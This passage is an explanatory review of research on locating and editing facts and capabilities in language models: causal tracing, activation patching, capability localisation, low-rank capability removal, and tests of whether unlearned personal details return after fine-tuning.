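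The layers where editing worked well differed between models but much less between datasets. They may be convenient places to add information, wherever the original fact is stored. Causal tracing still helps to find them, since Datta and colleagues report that it beats choosing layers at random, although their own gradient-based method usually did better.

Tracing effects match edit success more closely in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in the other, where edits still worked in layers with weak tracing effects. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. These comparisons are between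 layers, so they don't show that tracing can find the right layer for a particular fact.

The location of a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording.

### How an edit can work in the wrong place

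One explanation is that a strong enough signal from one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another mechanism, in which an edit opens a path that the intact model doesn't use.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 for prompts about Paris and −1 for prompts about Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second would push the answer towards Paris if it rose, but it is 0 on every prompt. The component therefore has no influence on which city the model names. Now an experimenter patches from a Paris prompt into a Rome prompt, but only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two outputs differ by $\sqrt{2}$ in that direction, so the result is

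$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\, v = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the answer moves towards Paris. Patching the whole output would have given $(1, 0)$ and changed nothing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. This could explain how ROME rewrites a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to these heads' outputs made the model more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads worked much less well, which looks like good evidence for the location.

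But the vectors came from the same activity measurements used to choose the heads, which gave the selected heads an advantage. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of the 24 single heads they picked at random, 5 were enough on their own. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a location unless equally well-trained edits fail elsewhere.

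### Capabilities instead of single facts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that individual facts can't be localised but shared capabilities can. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways and found that the locations for different wordings of the same fact overlapped by only 7% to 37%, depending on the method. In another test, zeroing the neurons said to store a fact lowered the probability of the right answer in 72% of cases, while zeroing random neurons did so in 83%.

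The method locates a capability by estimating each MLP neuron's contribution to the answers with integrated gradients, averaging it over a whole dataset, and keeping the neurons with unusually high or low scores. For GSM8K in Llama 2 7B, this selects 0.14% of the neurons. The neurons selected from two halves of the dataset overlapped by 96%, so the selection is far more stable than it is for single facts. But averaging over hundreds of problems would stabilise the ranking even if it mainly reflected the problems' shared format.

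Comparisons between datasets don't settle this. The neurons found with GSM8K overlapped by 92% with those found with MetaMath, but MetaMath consists largely of problems adapted from GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark. Emotion and IMDB, which both test recognising feelings or opinions in text, are a better test because they are less alike. Their neurons overlapped by 43%, only slightly more than the 40% overlap between Emotion and GSM8K.

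Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons by training them. These are the GSM8K scores of Llama 2 7B after one pass through the training data:

| Neurons trained | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Selected neurons only | 24.5% |
| Equally many random neurons | 0.0% |
| All other neurons, with the selected ones set to zero | 25.4% |

Training the selected neurons is efficient because so few are enough for the model to learn the task. But it learned the task just as well without them, so other parts of the model can carry it out too.

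Zeroing the GSM8K neurons gives even less evidence that mathematical ability is located in them. Llama 2 7B scored 0% on GSM8K beforehand, so its score couldn't fall. But zeroing them lowered its score on Emotion by 16 points and on IMDB by 37. The method seems to have found neurons that matter for many tasks, not neurons specific to mathematics.

### Removing a capability without choosing a location

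Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, don't select heads or neurons in advance. They built tests of 24 capabilities and compared removal methods on five of them in Llama 3.2 1B. Their method trains a small change to every attention and MLP weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared dimension $r$, the rank, is 2. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the change has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 4.2 million. Training narrows the gap between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, such as "bonjour" and "adios" when the task is to translate "hello" into French. It also penalises any effect on ordinary text.

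| Capability removed | Drop in target accuracy | Average over the 24 capabilities (50% before) | Perplexity (11.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 points | 49% | 11.2 |
| Common sense | 21 points | 47% | 11.2 |
| Indirect object identification | 43 points | 49% | 11.2 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 points | 50% | 11.1 |
| Analogies | 20 points | 48% | 11.1 |

SCALPEL's side effects look very small. By comparison, adding noise to ten components chosen by causal tracing lowered accuracy on indirect object identification by 38 points, but also raised perplexity to 104 and cut the general average to 4%. Only SCALPEL's changes were trained to avoid side effects, so this comparison doesn't show that tracing chose the wrong components.

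The tests are also coarse. Each capability has 200 to 400 questions, and a tenth of them are used for testing, so a 20-point drop means four to eight more wrong answers. The general average is not sensitive to losses in a single capability, since a 24-point drop on one of the 24 would lower it by 1 point.

Fu and colleagues infer that capabilities occupy only a few dimensions of the weights, partly because higher-rank changes generally removed less of a capability. But a rank-8 change can do everything a rank-2 change can, so its weaker effect must come from how the change was trained rather than the structure of the capability.

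SCALPEL shows that a capability score can fall selectively without first finding the right heads. This doesn't establish that the capability is spread across the model. The training objective is to make the two answers equally likely, and many different changes might do that. In the comparison above, each method modified only ten components, so the effect doesn't require changes throughout the model. Fu and colleagues say that the two-dimensional change isn't necessarily unique.

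### Blocked or gone?

An edit may remove the information the model needs to translate "hello", or only block access to it, in which case the model may still reach it through other answer formats or backup components.

One way to tell the difference is to retrain the model briefly on something else. If the missing knowledge returns even though the new training data didn't include it, the model must still have contained it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used this test on models in which they knew where the knowledge was.

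Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that successful removal did not depend on targeting the weights that localisation methods picked. Either location doesn't matter for removal, or the methods picked the wrong weights. Knowing the location makes it possible to tell which explanation is right.

To separate these possibilities, Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then used three existing methods to remove the details of three groups, and checked which weights had changed.

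Their measure of precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, although the model's answers suggested that removal had largely succeeded. A simple method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915.

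The researchers then fine-tuned the models on details of other people and asked for each removed detail 200 times. The models reproduced many of the removed email addresses after two of the existing methods, some after the third, and the fewest after the method that targeted the right weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, that method was only about as resistant as the best existing method.

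This fine-tuning adjusted only the last two layers, where the researchers had planted nothing. Much of the information that returned must therefore have remained in earlier layers, with its path to the output blocked. Some leaked addresses could have been lucky guesses, since an email address can often be inferred from a person's name.

So location can matter for removal, and existing methods can miss it. But the evidence comes from facts planted in an artificially confined location, and a capability such as arithmetic may have no comparable boundary. The experiment also counts leaks after a fixed amount of training, so it doesn't show how quickly removed knowledge returns.

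### Two different aims

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing by arguing that it is meant to find where the model carries information about a fact, not where a change would best alter the answer. On this view, a location can be correct even if it is a poor place to edit, and an edit can work at a location that doesn't carry the information.

This defence is reasonable, but if editing results can't count against a location, they can't count in its favour either, and many studies have used them as supporting evidence. Anyone who wants to change a model by editing a location also needs separate evidence that it is a good place to intervene.

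Knowing where a capability is located is more useful for editing when the removal has to last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers where a model looks up a fact, instead of the later components that extract it, because an attacker might find another way to extract a fact that is still in the residual stream.

The same idea suggests a test for the five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which seem to fetch numbers for later neurons to calculate with. Researchers could keep the heads switched off and train the rest of the model on a few arithmetic problems. If accuracy on new problems rose much faster than in a comparable model that had never learned arithmetic, most of the machinery for calculating must have survived the ablation. Repeating the test with the calculating neurons switched off instead would show which removal is harder to undo.
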